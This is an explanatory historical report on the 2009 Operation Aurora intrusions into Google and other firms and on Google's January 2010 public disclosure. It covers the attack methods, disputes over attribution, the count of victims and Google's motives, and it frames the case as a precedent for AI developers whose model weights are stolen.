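# Google's 2010 disclosure of the Operation Aurora break-in, and what it implies for an AI company whose model weights are stolen

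## The break-in at Google in 2009, and how companies treated such thefts before it

Operation Aurora was a series of break-ins at large companies in the second half of 2009. The attackers looked for source code, the human-readable instructions from which a company builds its software, and at Google they also tried to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google noticed them in its network in mid-December. On 12 January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, disclosed the theft in a blog post, *A new approach to China*, and wrote that the attack had come from China. Two days later the security company McAfee named the operation "Aurora", after a word its analysts had found in a file path inside two of the attackers' programs.

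AI companies have similar property that could be stolen. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. If someone steals the weights, the developer will have to decide whether to disclose the theft, when, and in how much detail. Companies whose source code was stolen faced the same decision earlier, and Google was among the first to disclose such a theft publicly.

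### Terms, and the four decisions

Disclosure means telling people outside the company about a break-in. It can be public, as Google's was, or confidential, as when a company tells only a government. Attribution is a judgement about who carried out the break-in, whether or not the evidence is shown. It is victim-led if the attacked company or investigators it hired state it publicly. An attacker may be state-linked because a government controls them, ordered the one job, or merely tolerates what they do. People who speak of state hackers often don't say which of these they mean.

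A company that finds a thief in its network has four things to decide:

1. whether to disclose the break-in
2. whether to say what the thief took
3. whether to name the other victims, if it knows of any
4. whether to name the attacker

A company can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the next, because the answers depend on different evidence and hurt different people. It may know within days that someone broke in but need months to work out which files were taken. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the only trace is in the logs, if anyone kept them. Naming other victims is difficult because they may not yet know about the break-in, and they have their own customers and shareholders to think about. A company can warn them privately. It can also publish indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can check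 their own machines without anyone naming them. Naming the attacker requires evidence that a single victim seldom has. It can also provoke a government or show the attacker how the investigators found him.

### What companies did before 2010

Before 2010, a company whose designs or code were stolen usually said nothing, and American law allowed this. California's breach-notification statute took effect in 2003 and most other states followed, but these laws required companies to warn people about the loss of personal data, such as names together with social security or bank card numbers, and didn't cover the theft of a chip design or code base. Securities law did require listed companies to tell investors about material events, meaning those a reasonable investor would want to know about. But each company judged for itself whether an event was material, and the US securities regulator issued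 no guidance on how to apply the requirement to break-ins until October 2011.

The custom of keeping thefts quiet is hard to document, because an unannounced theft leaves no public record. The best evidence for it is that people in the security industry found Google's post odd. Graham Cluley pointed out in *Google, China, Censorship and Hacking* that many organisations had suffered targeted attacks, and that Google had taken the "highly unusual step" of admitting to one. Drummond also called the disclosure "unusual".

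*In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010), a New York Times report published two days after Google's post, noted that accounts of Chinese high-technology espionage went back at least a decade. But most of those accounts did not come from the companies that had been robbed.

Titan Rain, the older of the two best-known examples, is the US government's name for a series of intrusions that began around 2003 and continued for at least three years. The intruders worked through machines in the Chinese province of Guangdong and reached networks at Lockheed Martin, Sandia National Laboratories, the army's Redstone Arsenal and NASA. Time magazine covered the intrusions at length in August 2005. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training body, publicly argued that only a military could show such discipline, but the intruders' style is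 weak evidence by itself. As far as anyone reported, they got no classified material.

In 2009, researchers at the InfoWar Monitor, a partnership between the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and the SecDev Group, a Canadian consultancy, exposed GhostNet, a spying network that had infected more than 1,295 computers in 103 countries. Villeneuve (2010) recalled in *Google's New Approach* that 30 percent of these were high-value targets such as foreign ministries, embassies, news organisations and NGOs. The partnership had also shown that TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, was censoring and recording politically sensitive messages.

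So by the end of 2009 an interested reader could learn a fair amount about the methods and the targets. For background, Google linked its own readers to a report by a US congressional commission, a presentation on GhostNet and Villeneuve's blog, none of which was a company's account of its own loss.

### How the attackers got in

The most specific account of the break-in at Google comes from a person with direct knowledge of the investigation, who spoke anonymously to the New York Times in April 2010. The Register relayed it in *Cyberattack lifted Google password system code, says report* (2010). *"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (Stamos, 2010) describes the wider pattern. Alex Stamos was a partner at iSEC Partners, a security consultancy investigating for several of the victims, and he set out the sequence of events his team kept finding. The two accounts are consistent.

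The break-in began when a Google employee in China clicked on a link sent through Microsoft's Messenger program. Stamos found a similar pattern at other companies, where a large share of the infected machines were in overseas offices and the attackers seemed to prefer to get in through chat and social networks. Symantec (2010), a maker of antivirus software, thought that emails to senior staff were the most likely lure. Its analysts were reasoning from the malicious files and from how such attacks usually happen, so the instant message account is better supported in Google's case, though it rests on only one witness.

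The link led to a web page that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, as soon as the employee opened it. NVD's *CVE-2010-0249* (2010), the entry for the flaw in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, confirms that attackers used the flaw in December 2009 and January 2010 during Operation Aurora, and classes it as a "use-after-free" error. A browser keeps the parts of a page as objects in memory, along with pointers that record where each object is. In the faulty versions, a page could make the browser delete an object but keep the pointer. The attackers' page could then fill the freed memory with its own data. When the browser next followed the old pointer, it treated that data as the deleted object and ran the attackers' instructions.

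The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were using it before Microsoft had released a fix. It was present in versions 6, 7 and 8 of the browser, but Microsoft's *Security Advisory 979352 Released* (2010) reported attacks only on version 6, which dated from 2001. Microsoft also called the browser "one of the vectors", so the attackers may have used others. Stamos mentions flaws in Adobe's Acrobat software as another way in.

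After taking control of the browser, the attackers installed a back door, a program that lets someone elsewhere operate the computer. Symantec named it Hydraq, and others called it Aurora. It could read, copy and delete files, stop other programs, wipe the system's event logs, and download and run more software. One component, built on the code of an open-source remote desktop tool, streamed the screen live so the attacker could watch the employee work.

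Hydraq received commands from control servers whose addresses its makers had written into the code. Investigators found such servers in Illinois, Texas and Taiwan, some of them running on stolen customer accounts at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company. The connection imitated SSL, the standard encryption for web traffic, so it did not stand out. Many of the addresses belonged to dynamic DNS services, which let a customer point a fixed name at a new machine within minutes. Stamos saw the attackers use this to move their servers ahead of the investigators. He therefore advised companies to log every lookup of a dynamic DNS name if they wanted to find out whether the same attackers had broken in.

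In the pattern Stamos describes, the attackers started from one employee's infected computer and used administrator credentials stored on it to gain more rights on the company's Windows network. They then targeted the Active Directory server, which holds the accounts and scrambled passwords of the whole staff. In some cases their software waited on a machine until an administrator logged in, then captured the scrambled password for cracking. With working passwords, they could enter through the company's VPN, its remote-access system, and no longer needed Hydraq. Every victim iSEC worked with had company-wide antivirus software, but it stopped neither the first infection nor the spread.

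The attackers' next steps varied by victim. At Google, they moved on to computers used by what the Times called "a critical group of software developers" at the headquarters in Mountain View, California. At some point they also got into Moma, an internal directory that records what each employee works on. They may have used it to find the developers they wanted, since they appeared to know those developers' names. They used the developers' computers to reach a source code repository, the central store where programmers keep every version of their work. They copied code to machines at Rackspace, and from there to a destination the Times could not name.

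Companies generally protected their source code repositories poorly. Dmitri Alperovitch, who led threat research at McAfee, said the ones his team saw in these attacks were wide open, because companies had focused on protecting financial and personal data and nobody had thought to secure the code. He said the attackers' main aim was to get into the repositories of technology, security and defence companies, and possibly to alter the code.

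The attack on Gaia, Google's password system, was part of a campaign that lasted months. The attack itself took less than two days, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack Targeted Google Password System*, which drew on the same Times report.

### What they took

In January 2010 Google said only that it had lost intellectual property. The press reported the rest in two instalments three years apart, both based on anonymous sources.

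The first concerned Gaia, the program that let users sign in once to reach Gmail, Google's business applications and most of its other services. The Times's source said that the attackers had copied Gaia's source code. Some retellings exaggerated this. SC Magazine wrote that the attackers had stolen the "password system", which sounds like a theft of passwords, though it added that they had taken none from Gmail users. The source code alone would not let the attackers into anyone's account, but they could study it for flaws. Independent experts told the Times there was a possibility, "however faint", that they would find weaknesses unknown to Google. Google kept using the system, changed its security soon after the break-in, and declined to comment on the report.

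Each change Google made to Gaia made the thief's copy of the code less useful for attacking it. Stolen weights differ in this respect, because the developer cannot change a copy that is running on someone else's computers.

In May 2013, the Washington Post reported that the attackers had also reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets. The story, carried by the Japan Times (2013), drew on current and former government officials. The database recorded US court orders requiring Google to hand over data from certain Gmail accounts. Anyone who read it could learn which Chinese agents in the United States had come under suspicion, and the officials thought the attackers were after this information. The officials did not know how much the attackers had managed to read.

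If the officials were right, the break-in was meant for counterintelligence as well as stealing code, and the most sensitive loss was as much the US government's as Google's. But the claim came without forensic detail, and officials who speak anonymously about espionage may have their own motives. The Gaia report is somewhat more credible, because its source had direct knowledge of Google's own investigation.

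### Who they were

"China hacked Google" can mean that the attack came through machines in China, that people in China carried it out, or that the Chinese government ordered it. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

Google vouched for the first of these but did not publish its reasons. The network traces visible to outsiders led to hosting companies in the United States and to Taiwan, as one would expect of careful attackers from anywhere. Gunter Ollmann, vice president of research at the security company Damballa, said in Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property* that investigators of such an attack could probably, at best, realistically identify only the attackers' country.

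HBGary, a security company that analyzed the malware, judged the code to be Chinese in language but could not connect it to any government body. Symantec found that the components for watching a victim's screen dated from 2006, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *More details emerge on Hydraq trojan*. Joe Stewart of SecureWorks had independently concluded that parts of the program were four years old. So someone had kept a private tool working for years, which sounds more like an established group than a one-off venture. Index on Censorship noted in February 2010 that US analysts believed they had identified the Chinese author of the critical code, although whoever wrote the code was not necessarily the person who used it.

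Analysts disagreed about how sophisticated the attack was, and people drew conclusions from this about whether a state was involved. Google had called the attack "highly sophisticated". Symantec's analysts thought the staging was impressive but the malware was ordinary. Hydraq had no special tricks against debugging or analysis, only basic scrambling in parts of its code, and it disguised part of its traffic by inverting every bit. Damballa's researchers went further. They counted infected systems in seven countries by the time Google detected the attack and in 22 by the time of the announcement, and concluded that it was an unremarkable botnet, a network of hijacked computers of the kind that criminals run. Ollmann complained, in a statement that eWeek printed, that other companies had explained the operation "using a military vernacular".

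This is a useful corrective, but judgements about sophistication are subjective, and ordinary techniques don't rule out a state, which has no reason to use its best tools where ordinary ones will do. Stamos also found nothing particularly novel in the techniques, but he rated the attackers' skill and patience well above what most companies could handle. The choice of targets is harder to reconcile with common crime, because there is no obvious market for the email of human rights activists.

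Even people who thought the Chinese state was involved disagreed about how. Within days, VeriSign's iDefense laboratory blamed agents of the state or their proxies. Robert Graham, who ran the firm Errata Security, doubted that the government was directing the attacks. He thought repressive governments encourage nationalist groups and let them carry out attacks.

In February 2010, investigators seemed to have located the source of the attacks much more precisely. Reuters' *Probe Traces Google Hack to Chinese Schools* (2010) relayed a New York Times report that they had traced the attacks to computers at Shanghai Jiaotong University, one of the country's best, and at the Lanxiang Vocational School in Shandong Province, which the Times said had ties to the military. The investigators suspected a link to a computer science class that a Ukrainian professor taught at Lanxiang. They also thought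 the attacks might have begun as early as April 2009.

Both schools denied involvement. Li Zixiang, the Communist Party chief at Lanxiang, said in remarks published by CCTV (2010) that the school had no relationship with the military, had never employed foreign staff and had no Ukrainian teacher. He asked his accusers to show their evidence. A representative of the Shanghai university argued, in Khaleej Times' *Chinese schools deny link to Google attack* (2010), that even if its computers appeared to be involved, the hackers need not have been there. That point is technically sound, and Computerworld's *Chinese schools deny role in Google hack* (2010) also noted that attackers elsewhere could have used the schools' addresses to hide their own. By April, according to CBS News, the investigators believed that the true origin "may have been concealed", so the schools' apparent involvement is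 weak evidence of who was responsible.

Better technical evidence came in 2012, when O'Gorman and McDonald's report for Symantec, *The Elderwood Project*, linked Hydraq to a group that had been carrying out attacks for three years. In 2012, attackers were spreading a Trojan, a malicious program in disguise, through a zero-day in Adobe's Flash Player. Its code was scrambled in the same particular way as Hydraq's and that of a second Trojan, which arrived through a zero-day in Internet Explorer. The newer attacks also shared control servers, and three of them used the same Flash file, which contained a variable named "Elderwood". O'Gorman and McDonald tied eight zero-days to the group, and counted about eight serious ones worldwide in all of 2011. The group mainly targeted suppliers to the defence industry, followed by human rights organisations, including Amnesty International's Hong Kong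 site.

That list of targets resembles Google's attackers closely. On the question of the state, however, the two analysts stopped short. Only a large criminal organisation, attackers with a state's support or a state itself could have the resources for such work, they wrote, and they did not choose among these. The link to Hydraq also has a weak spot that their own report helps to explain. They suspected a division of labour, in which skilled developers build the exploits and the kits and less skilled operators use them. If that is so, common code may show a common supplier where it seems to show a common team. MITRE's *Hydraq* (2018), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, names Elderwood as the first user of the program, against Google. It adds that other Chinese groups later used variants, possibly including APT17. (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a skilled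 group that stays inside a network for a long time, usually to spy, and investigators number the groups they can tell apart.)

The only direct claim that the leadership in Beijing ordered the break-in comes from a leaked diplomatic cable. The US embassy sent it to Washington in early 2010, and WikiLeaks published it that December. In the passage RNZ reproduced, the embassy said a "well-placed contact" claimed that China's government had coordinated the break-in at Google, and that the operations "were directed at the Politburo Standing Committee level". The Standing Committee is the small group at the top of the Communist Party. KUNC (2010), an American public radio station, described the contact as a Chinese government source. In the text of the cable, which a blog reposted as *US embassy cables* (2010), another contact claimed that a top leader was working with Baidu, Google's Chinese competitor,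 against Google.

This is one contact's statement, recorded by a diplomat, and readers of the cable can't tell how the contact knew. Headlines soon presented it as a finding. The second contact does not corroborate the first, because he spoke about a campaign against Google's business, not the break-in. China's foreign ministry had already denied government involvement, and its spokesman Qin Gang had called the accusation "irresponsible and driven by ulterior motives".

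A capable group working from China remains the most probable culprit. The Chinese state probably backed the group too, but the case for this rests much more on motive than on evidence that investigators have made public. The state would have wanted both the dissidents' mail and the list of surveillance orders.

### How many companies

Uncertainty about which intrusions were related also explains most of the disagreement over how many companies the attackers hit. Google reported "at least twenty" others. Within two days, the Washington Post put the figure at 34. According to Stamos, Google notified more than 30 other companies, and later investigations suggested that over a hundred may have been targets.

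Google's count of the other victims was a minimum, because its investigation was still running and it was still contacting the companies concerned. It probably found them by tracing the attack back to a control server, which is how Richard Stiennon, an analyst at the firm IT-Harvest, read its post. Such a server shows only the companies whose infected machines reported to it, and these attackers had several servers, so anyone who examined a different one would have found a different list of victims.

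Whether the victims number in the thirties or more than a hundred depends on whether an earlier campaign is counted as part of the same operation. In July 2009 someone attacked about 100 IT companies. iDefense compared the two attacks and found different malware but similar control servers. Both sets of servers used the same dynamic DNS service and the same American hosting company, and their network addresses were six apart. iDefense thought it possible that the two attacks were the same operation, in which case some of the victims had had intruders in their networks for half a year. Symantec had separately seen an early version of Hydraq that July, hidden in a PDF file. Stamos, who gave the higher figure, warned that it was difficult to say how closely the July attackers were related to Google's.

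The figures also measure different things. Google wrote that the other companies had been "similarly targeted", while Stamos describes Google's calls to them as notices that they were infected. An attacker can target a company without getting in, or infect a machine there without taking anything important. Adobe, which learned on 2 January that it had been attacked, said it had no evidence that the intruders had compromised sensitive information. Google gave no names, and few of the companies it warned came forward, so outsiders could not tell which had only received a malicious link and which had lost code.

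## Google's announcement of 12 January 2010: what it said, what it left out and why it was made

Google announced the break-in 29 days after noticing it. During those weeks its leaders were also arguing about censorship. Since January 2006 the company had run Google.cn, a search engine for the Chinese market, and removed results that the Chinese government objected to. In its post of 12 January, Google disclosed the theft and said it would stop censoring results. Censorship caused most of the argument inside the company and also shaped how people read the disclosure.

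### From detection to publication

Heather Adkins, Google's information security manager, and her colleagues spotted unusual activity on 14 December 2009. The date comes from Android Authority's summary of *Hacking Google*, Google's film series about its security teams, in *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022).

By coincidence, Drummond gave a long interview the next day to Rebecca MacKinnon, a co-founder of the blogging network Global Voices Online. In *Google rules*, MacKinnon (2010) quotes him defending the company's policy of staying in difficult countries and pushing back against censors, because "the alternative is: you're not there at all". Four weeks later he signed a post that threatened to leave China. This suggests that the attack changed the company's mind, although Drummond may not have heard of it when he spoke, or may have had reasons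 to hide any doubts. When MacKinnon later asked him whether management had already been reconsidering the policy in December, he didn't answer directly.

The investigation began in one conference room and grew to take over a whole building. Specialists came in from Google's offices around the world and pulled hard drives from computers all over the Mountain View campus. In *Inside Google's China misfortune*, an excerpt from *In the Plex*, Levy (2011) described policy lawyers working alongside the engineers to decide what the company should do. Google co-founder Sergey Brin supervised the investigation personally and moved his office into the security team's building, according to a person familiar with it cited in Worthen's Wall Street Journal article *Soviet-Born Brin Has Shaped Google's Stand on China* (2010).

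At first the intruders changed their methods faster than the security team could respond. Google got them out by taking all its employees off the network and resetting every password. Android Authority gave no date for this, but MacKinnon wrote that the attack lasted into early January. If so, Google had a practical reason to stay quiet for most of the four weeks, since the intruders would have learned from an announcement how much Google had seen. But no one who described the delay gave this as the reason.

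As the engineers traced the attack, they found that other companies had been hit and that the attackers were interested in human rights activists. Drummond described it to Levy as "hacking with a purpose" rather than "a classic hack". Google began warning people before its public announcement. In early January, officials at Stanford University told Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old student and Tibetan activist, to contact the company. Drummond told her that someone in China had hacked her Gmail account. Helft and Markoff reported that she let Google examine her laptop, and that the company found no malicious software but confirmed that someone had entered the account. Google would not tell the reporters whether it had warned other activists.

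The US government also knew in advance. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said in a statement on the day of the post that Google had briefed her department (reprinted in Anderson, 2010). The White House press secretary, Robert Gibbs, said the next day that Google had briefed the White House too.

### The argument among Google's leaders

Brin, his co-founder Larry Page and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, ran Google at the time. The fullest early account of their argument is Vascellaro's *A Heated Debate at the Top* (2010), which the Wall Street Journal published the day after the post. It relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions, one of whom said all three men agreed to disclose the attack because they wanted to break with what they saw as companies' conspiratorial habit of keeping such attacks secret.

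Schmidt and Brin disagreed about China. Schmidt argued, as he long had, that doing business there was moral because it might help to open up the country. Brin thought Google had tried that for long enough and could no longer justify censoring its results. According to Levy, the executives decided on 10 January, two days before the announcement, when Page sided with Brin and Schmidt accepted defeat. Levy had also heard, from a source without first-hand knowledge, that Brin had threatened to resign. Brin said through a spokesperson that he didn't recall this.

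Page's vote was probably decisive. He and Brin together held 58 percent of the shareholders' votes and Schmidt less than 10, according to *Google Founders Likely Force Behind China Stand*, a news report from that week. Page had not always sided with Brin. At the 2008 shareholders' meeting, Page and Schmidt voted down a motion against the company's censorship in China and Brin abstained, as the journalist Ken Auletta recalled in Plesser's *Sergey Brin is Force Behind Google's Showdown with China* (2010).

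Rachel Whetstone, who ran public policy and communications, wrote several drafts of the statement and showed them to the three. Vascellaro reported that the drafting took weeks, so it must have started well before the vote on censorship. Google would therefore probably have disclosed the break-in whatever the executives decided about Google.cn.

They worried that the Chinese authorities would punish Google's employees in the country, so they added a sentence saying that executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge of the staff in China. For the same reason, they told most of the China staff only minutes before the post went up. The post appeared at 6 a.m. Beijing time, and many employees there learned of it when colleagues woke them. That afternoon Google sent everyone home with tickets to the film *Avatar*. The next day Brin and other executives tried to explain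 themselves by teleconference, and Julie Zhu, who handled relations with the Chinese government, told them they should have kept fighting.

### What Google said about the attacker

The post is about a page and a half long. Google began with the attack on its own network and the theft of "intellectual property", and then set out what else it had found:

- The attackers had similarly targeted at least twenty other large companies, in the internet, finance, technology, media and chemical sectors among others. Google was in the process of notifying them.
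- A primary goal had been the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google believed the attackers had failed. They appeared to have accessed only two accounts, and had seen details such as the date of creation and subject lines, but not the contents of any email.
- Separately from the attack, unknown people had "routinely" accessed the accounts of dozens of users in the United States, China and Europe who advocated human rights in China. They had probably tricked the users into giving up their passwords, or had put malicious software on their computers.

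Drummond did not write that the Chinese government was responsible. He described the attack as "originating from China" and the people who got into the activists' accounts as "third parties". He used the words "Chinese government" once, when he said Google would talk to it about running an unfiltered search engine. Even in the passage on censorship, he did not say who had made the "attempts over the past year to further limit free speech".

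But the argument of the post makes little sense unless the government was involved. The attackers' interest in activists' mail already suggested that a state was responsible, and a company robbed by ordinary thieves would not respond by defying Chinese censorship law. Drummond wrote that the attacks and the surveillance, "combined with" the limits on free speech, had led Google to review its business in China. Brin, Page and Schmidt deliberately included some of this language. Vascellaro reported that they wanted the post to address human rights as well as the attack, and that the clause about free speech did so most strongly.

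Many readers inferred that Google was blaming the Chinese government. A writer at The Next Web (2010) thought Google could be ending censorship only to get back at the government for something. Interviewing Drummond for the radio programme Marketplace, Kai Ryssdal first said "You don't actually say it", then said he gathered that Google knew or suspected who was behind the attacks (*Google reconsiders approach in China*, 2010). A White House spokesman spoke of the intrusion "that Google attributes to China", which could mean the country or its government. Villeneuve, who had studied Chinese surveillance for years, read the announcement more strictly and wrote the day after it appeared that the attribution to the government was "unclear".

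Two days after the post, an interviewer asked Drummond whether Google held the Chinese government directly responsible. "No," he answered, according to the transcript of NPR's *Google Executive Weighs In On China, Censorship* (2010). "We don't have definitive evidence, one way or the other". In the same answer, he repeated the main reason for suspecting the government, saying the attack was organised and politically motivated because it had clearly targeted human rights activists.

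This wording let Google tell activists and the US government what it suspected without having to prove anything. Google could also still open talks with Beijing, which an outright accusation would have made harder. But the public heard an accusation anyway, and no one outside the company could check the evidence for it.

Google later described the post as more explicit than it was. *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, a 2022 Google page promoting the film series, claimed that in 2010 the company had announced "a sophisticated nation-state attack". The post had not used that term, and the page offered no evidence for the stronger claim. The film names China's government as the culprit, according to Android Authority. These later accounts may draw on intelligence that Google lacked in January 2010, or they may state what the company believed all along.

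### Facts Google lacked and facts it withheld

Google may have left each gap in the post because it did not yet know the answer, or because it knew and kept quiet for security, legal or commercial reasons. The evidence differs from one gap to the next.

Google must have known the names of the other victims, because it was notifying them, but it withheld them from the post. The number was less certain, and "at least twenty" was a fair way to put it in January. In an update on 22 March, Google still gave the figure as "more than twenty", but specified that these were US companies. Leaving out the names let each company decide whether to come forward, and most did not. *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010) reports that, three months after the post, Google's executives were saying in private that they had been far more open than any of the other victims.

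Google also seems to have chosen the phrase "intellectual property" deliberately. The phrase covered the source code of Gaia, the company's password system. Investigators may not have known in the first days which files had been taken, but that would explain only a brief silence. In March, Google gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a classified briefing, and a person familiar with the testimony told Markoff that the company did not describe the stolen software even there. Yet the Wall Street Journal's interview with Brin that same month already mentioned stolen "proprietary computer code", judging by the summary in the Benton Institute's *Brin Drove Google's Pullback*.

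Google may have kept quiet about the stolen code for security reasons. The thieves already knew what they had taken, but silence could stop other hackers from learning that the code was in circulation and trying to get a copy, and it gave Google time to strengthen the system. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, told Markoff that an intruder in a code repository most wants to find flaws that have not yet been fixed. This is a good reason for vagueness in a public post, but a weaker one for saying nothing to senators who routinely handle secrets. Google also had an obvious commercial interest in not discussing the theft, because the business customers who bought its online services also signed in through Gaia. Google's executives declined to explain, and told Markoff only that they had dealt with the matter in January.

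Google seems to have left out who the attackers were mostly because it lacked proof. Drummond said so on the radio, and years later outside analysts with more data still stopped short of naming the government. But Google had more information than it published. Vascellaro's sources told her that employees were gathering evidence which they believed linked the attack to "China and Chinese authorities". Google probably held back a suspicion that it couldn't prove, and it also had to consider its employees in Beijing and Shanghai.

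The law may explain another omission. If the officials who spoke to the Washington Post in 2013 were right, the attackers had also reached a database of court orders for the surveillance of Gmail users. Such orders are normally secret, so Google could hardly have mentioned the database in a blog post even if it knew about the intrusion. A similar story was circulating within weeks of the announcement. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, noted a theory that the hackers had exposed an "internal intercept system" at Google. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had opened an essay with a version of it, but by 8 February he doubted that it was true, as he wrote in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (2010). The 2013 report makes the rumour more plausible, although the officials described a list of targets rather than a system for tapping accounts.

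The most reassuring part of the post is Drummond's statement that the attackers had reached only two Gmail accounts and had not seen the contents of any emails. Levy seems to contradict this, writing that the hackers had dug into dissidents' accounts and obtained their contacts, their plans and "their most private information". He may have combined the two accounts reached in the attack on Google with the dozens that someone had entered by targeting the users themselves. Drummond gave no such limit on what the intruders had seen in the dozens, and anyone who logs in with a stolen password can normally read everything. Drummond's statement about email contents may therefore have been accurate, but it covered only a small part of the spying that Google had discovered.

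### Why Google went public

No law required Google to disclose the break-in, and most of the other victims did not disclose theirs. People have attributed Google's decision to principle, a wish to protect others and its business troubles in China.

The argument that Google acted on principle rests mainly on Brin. His family left the Soviet Union when he was six, partly because of anti-Semitism, and he told The Wall Street Journal (2010) that China's censorship and its surveillance of dissidents had "the same earmarks of totalitarianism". He said his doubts grew after the 2008 Beijing Olympics, when the authorities increased censorship and interfered more with Google's business. He called the attack the "straw that broke the camel's back". Levy's insiders noticed that he minded the theft of intellectual property much less than the use of Gmail to identify a government's critics.

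Other records confirm that relations had been getting worse. In 2008 Chinese officials wanted Google to censor Google.com as well as the Chinese site, and Google did not comply. A former executive told Helft and Markoff that the officials dropped the demand after the Olympics, but Levy wrote that their demands grew. In March 2009 Google reported that China was blocking YouTube, after a video that seemed to show Chinese police beating Tibetans appeared on the site. In June officials ordered the company to stop linking to sites that they called pornographic. The CECC, a US congressional commission on China, records both events in *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet Open in Response to Google*.

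Almost everything known about Brin's motives comes from Brin, people close to him or anonymous insiders, and when he spoke to The Wall Street Journal in March, a spokeswoman said he was speaking for the company. These sources had reason to present the decision as a matter of conscience. But the first report of the debate, which appeared within a day of the post, was awkward for Google because it described the chief executive arguing against the stand the company had just taken.

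Google's spokesman Gabriel Stricker gave a different motive, telling Helft and Markoff that the company went public partly to alert activists whose accounts might have been compromised. Google could privately warn the people it had identified, as it did with Seldon, but a public post could also reach those it had missed. The advice about antivirus software, suspicious links and passwords was of some use to them.

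The post was much less useful to other companies. It contained no indicators of compromise, so security teams could not use it to check their own networks for the attack. Drummond told users to install patches and update their browsers, but Microsoft had not yet released a patch for the Internet Explorer flaw that let the attackers in. Google may have given technical details to the companies it called, or may have been waiting for Microsoft's patch. Either way, Google does not seem to have written the post mainly to protect other companies.

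Sceptics thought that Google was disguising a commercial retreat. The Chinese company Baidu led the search market. Levy noted that Google.cn suffered unexplained outages while Baidu ran smoothly, and Fortune's *What Google in China shows* (2010) described Chinese firms copying Google's innovations while enjoying the government's favour. According to Miller's *New Book on Google Shows Gaffes in China* (2011), Levy concluded that the break had been inevitable because the business was troubled from the start. In a collection of reactions by The Rumpus, *What Smart People Are Saying About Google.cn* (2010), the writer Evgeny Morozov dismissed the threat to leave as a publicity stunt aimed at Europe. A CBS News commentator complained in *Google: Smoke Clears and the Waffling Starts* that Google had collected the praise while its filters were still running. They ran until 22 March, when Google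 began sending Google.cn users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

Google's own statements suggest that it did not have a business reason to leave China. Drummond told MacKinnon that the company had just had its most successful quarter ever there. He also told James Fallows of the Atlantic that Google had been gaining market share, according to a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Interview with Google's chief legal officer on China policy*. A press article quoted in *Behind Google's Recent Decision About China* (Slashdot, 2010) put that share at about 36 percent, which would make Google a clear second but hardly a failure. Schmidt, the executive most identified with the business case for China, wanted to stay, and he would probably have been the first to see it if leaving had been good business. *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end for Eric Schmidt?* (Weintraub, 2011)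 quotes Auletta as writing that Schmidt "did not hide his belief" that Google belonged in the world's largest consumer market.

Still, Google had little money at stake for a company of its size. Drummond called the Chinese revenue "immaterial", and Boston University's *Google v. China* gave $300 million as the sum at risk. Much of the income came from Chinese exporters who advertised to customers abroad, and Google could hope to keep some of that without Google.cn. Acting on principle therefore put a smaller share of Google's income at risk than it would have for a company that earned much of its money in China.

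The commercial explanation also does not easily explain why Google disclosed the break-in. A company that wanted to leave a disappointing market could have blamed censorship alone, and Google had two years of grievances to cite. It did not need to embarrass itself, as a business that asked people to trust it with their mail, by admitting that someone had broken into its network and stolen its property. Brin, Page and Schmidt agreed to admit this even while they were fighting about China, so the wish to break the industry's silence probably explains the admission better than anything they disagreed about.

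## What the other victims and the software makers did after Google spoke

Google's leaders wanted to end the industry's habit of hiding break-ins, but few of the other victims followed their example. Of the 34 companies in the Washington Post's count, four (about 12 percent) have publicly confirmed that they were targets. Three of the four spoke in January 2010, and none of those three admitted losing anything of value. *Morgan Stanley hacked by China politburo?* (Goff, 2011) cites an estimate of more than 200 victims by Christopher Day of Terremark, a company that sold security services. If that estimate is right, the share is at most 2 percent.

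### Confirmations, hints and leaks

Adobe published a short notice on 12 January, hours after Google's post, according to The Irish Times' *Adobe confirms online attack* (2010). The notice, which Threatpost reprinted in *Adobe confirms coordinated sophisticated cyber attack* (2010), described a "sophisticated, coordinated attack against corporate network systems managed by Adobe and other companies". Adobe, which had known about the attack for ten days, did not say where it came from, and Helft and Markoff reported that the company did not know whether it was linked to the attack on Google. But Adobe was already in contact with other victims, so it may have known that Google was about to publish.

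Rackspace, the hosting company, followed a day or so later. Its statement, quoted in CRN's *Rackspace Server Also Hit In Google Attack*, said that attackers had compromised one server, that no customer data was affected and that the company was "a very small part of this situation". Rackspace had less to gain from silence than most victims, because anyone tracing the stolen code to its servers would eventually have identified the company.

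Juniper, a maker of network equipment, said on 14 January that it was investigating an incident "involving a sophisticated and targeted attack against a number of companies". IT World Canada's *Juniper, Symantec investigating after Google attack* said this stopped short of admitting a break-in. A day later, Ando and Finkle's *Juniper confirms cyber attack after Google case* quoted much the same words as confirmation that Juniper was a victim. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies, is the fourth confirmed victim, and its confirmation seems to date from 2019. That year, in *9 Years After*, Andy Ellis recalled the attack as a shock that made companies face a threat previously "only whispered about around the watercooler".

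The count of four leaves out Intel, which is harder to classify. In a passage of its annual report reproduced in The Hill's *Intel also targeted in January cyberattack* (2010), Intel told investors that attempts to break into its systems "are sometimes successful" and mentioned a "recent and sophisticated incident" at around the same time as Google's. A spokesman said that "the only connection is timing", according to The Independent's *Intel says hackers attacked around time Google hit*. He also said that Intel knew of no stolen intellectual property, as *Intel Suffered Hacker Attack Same Time As Google's* reported.

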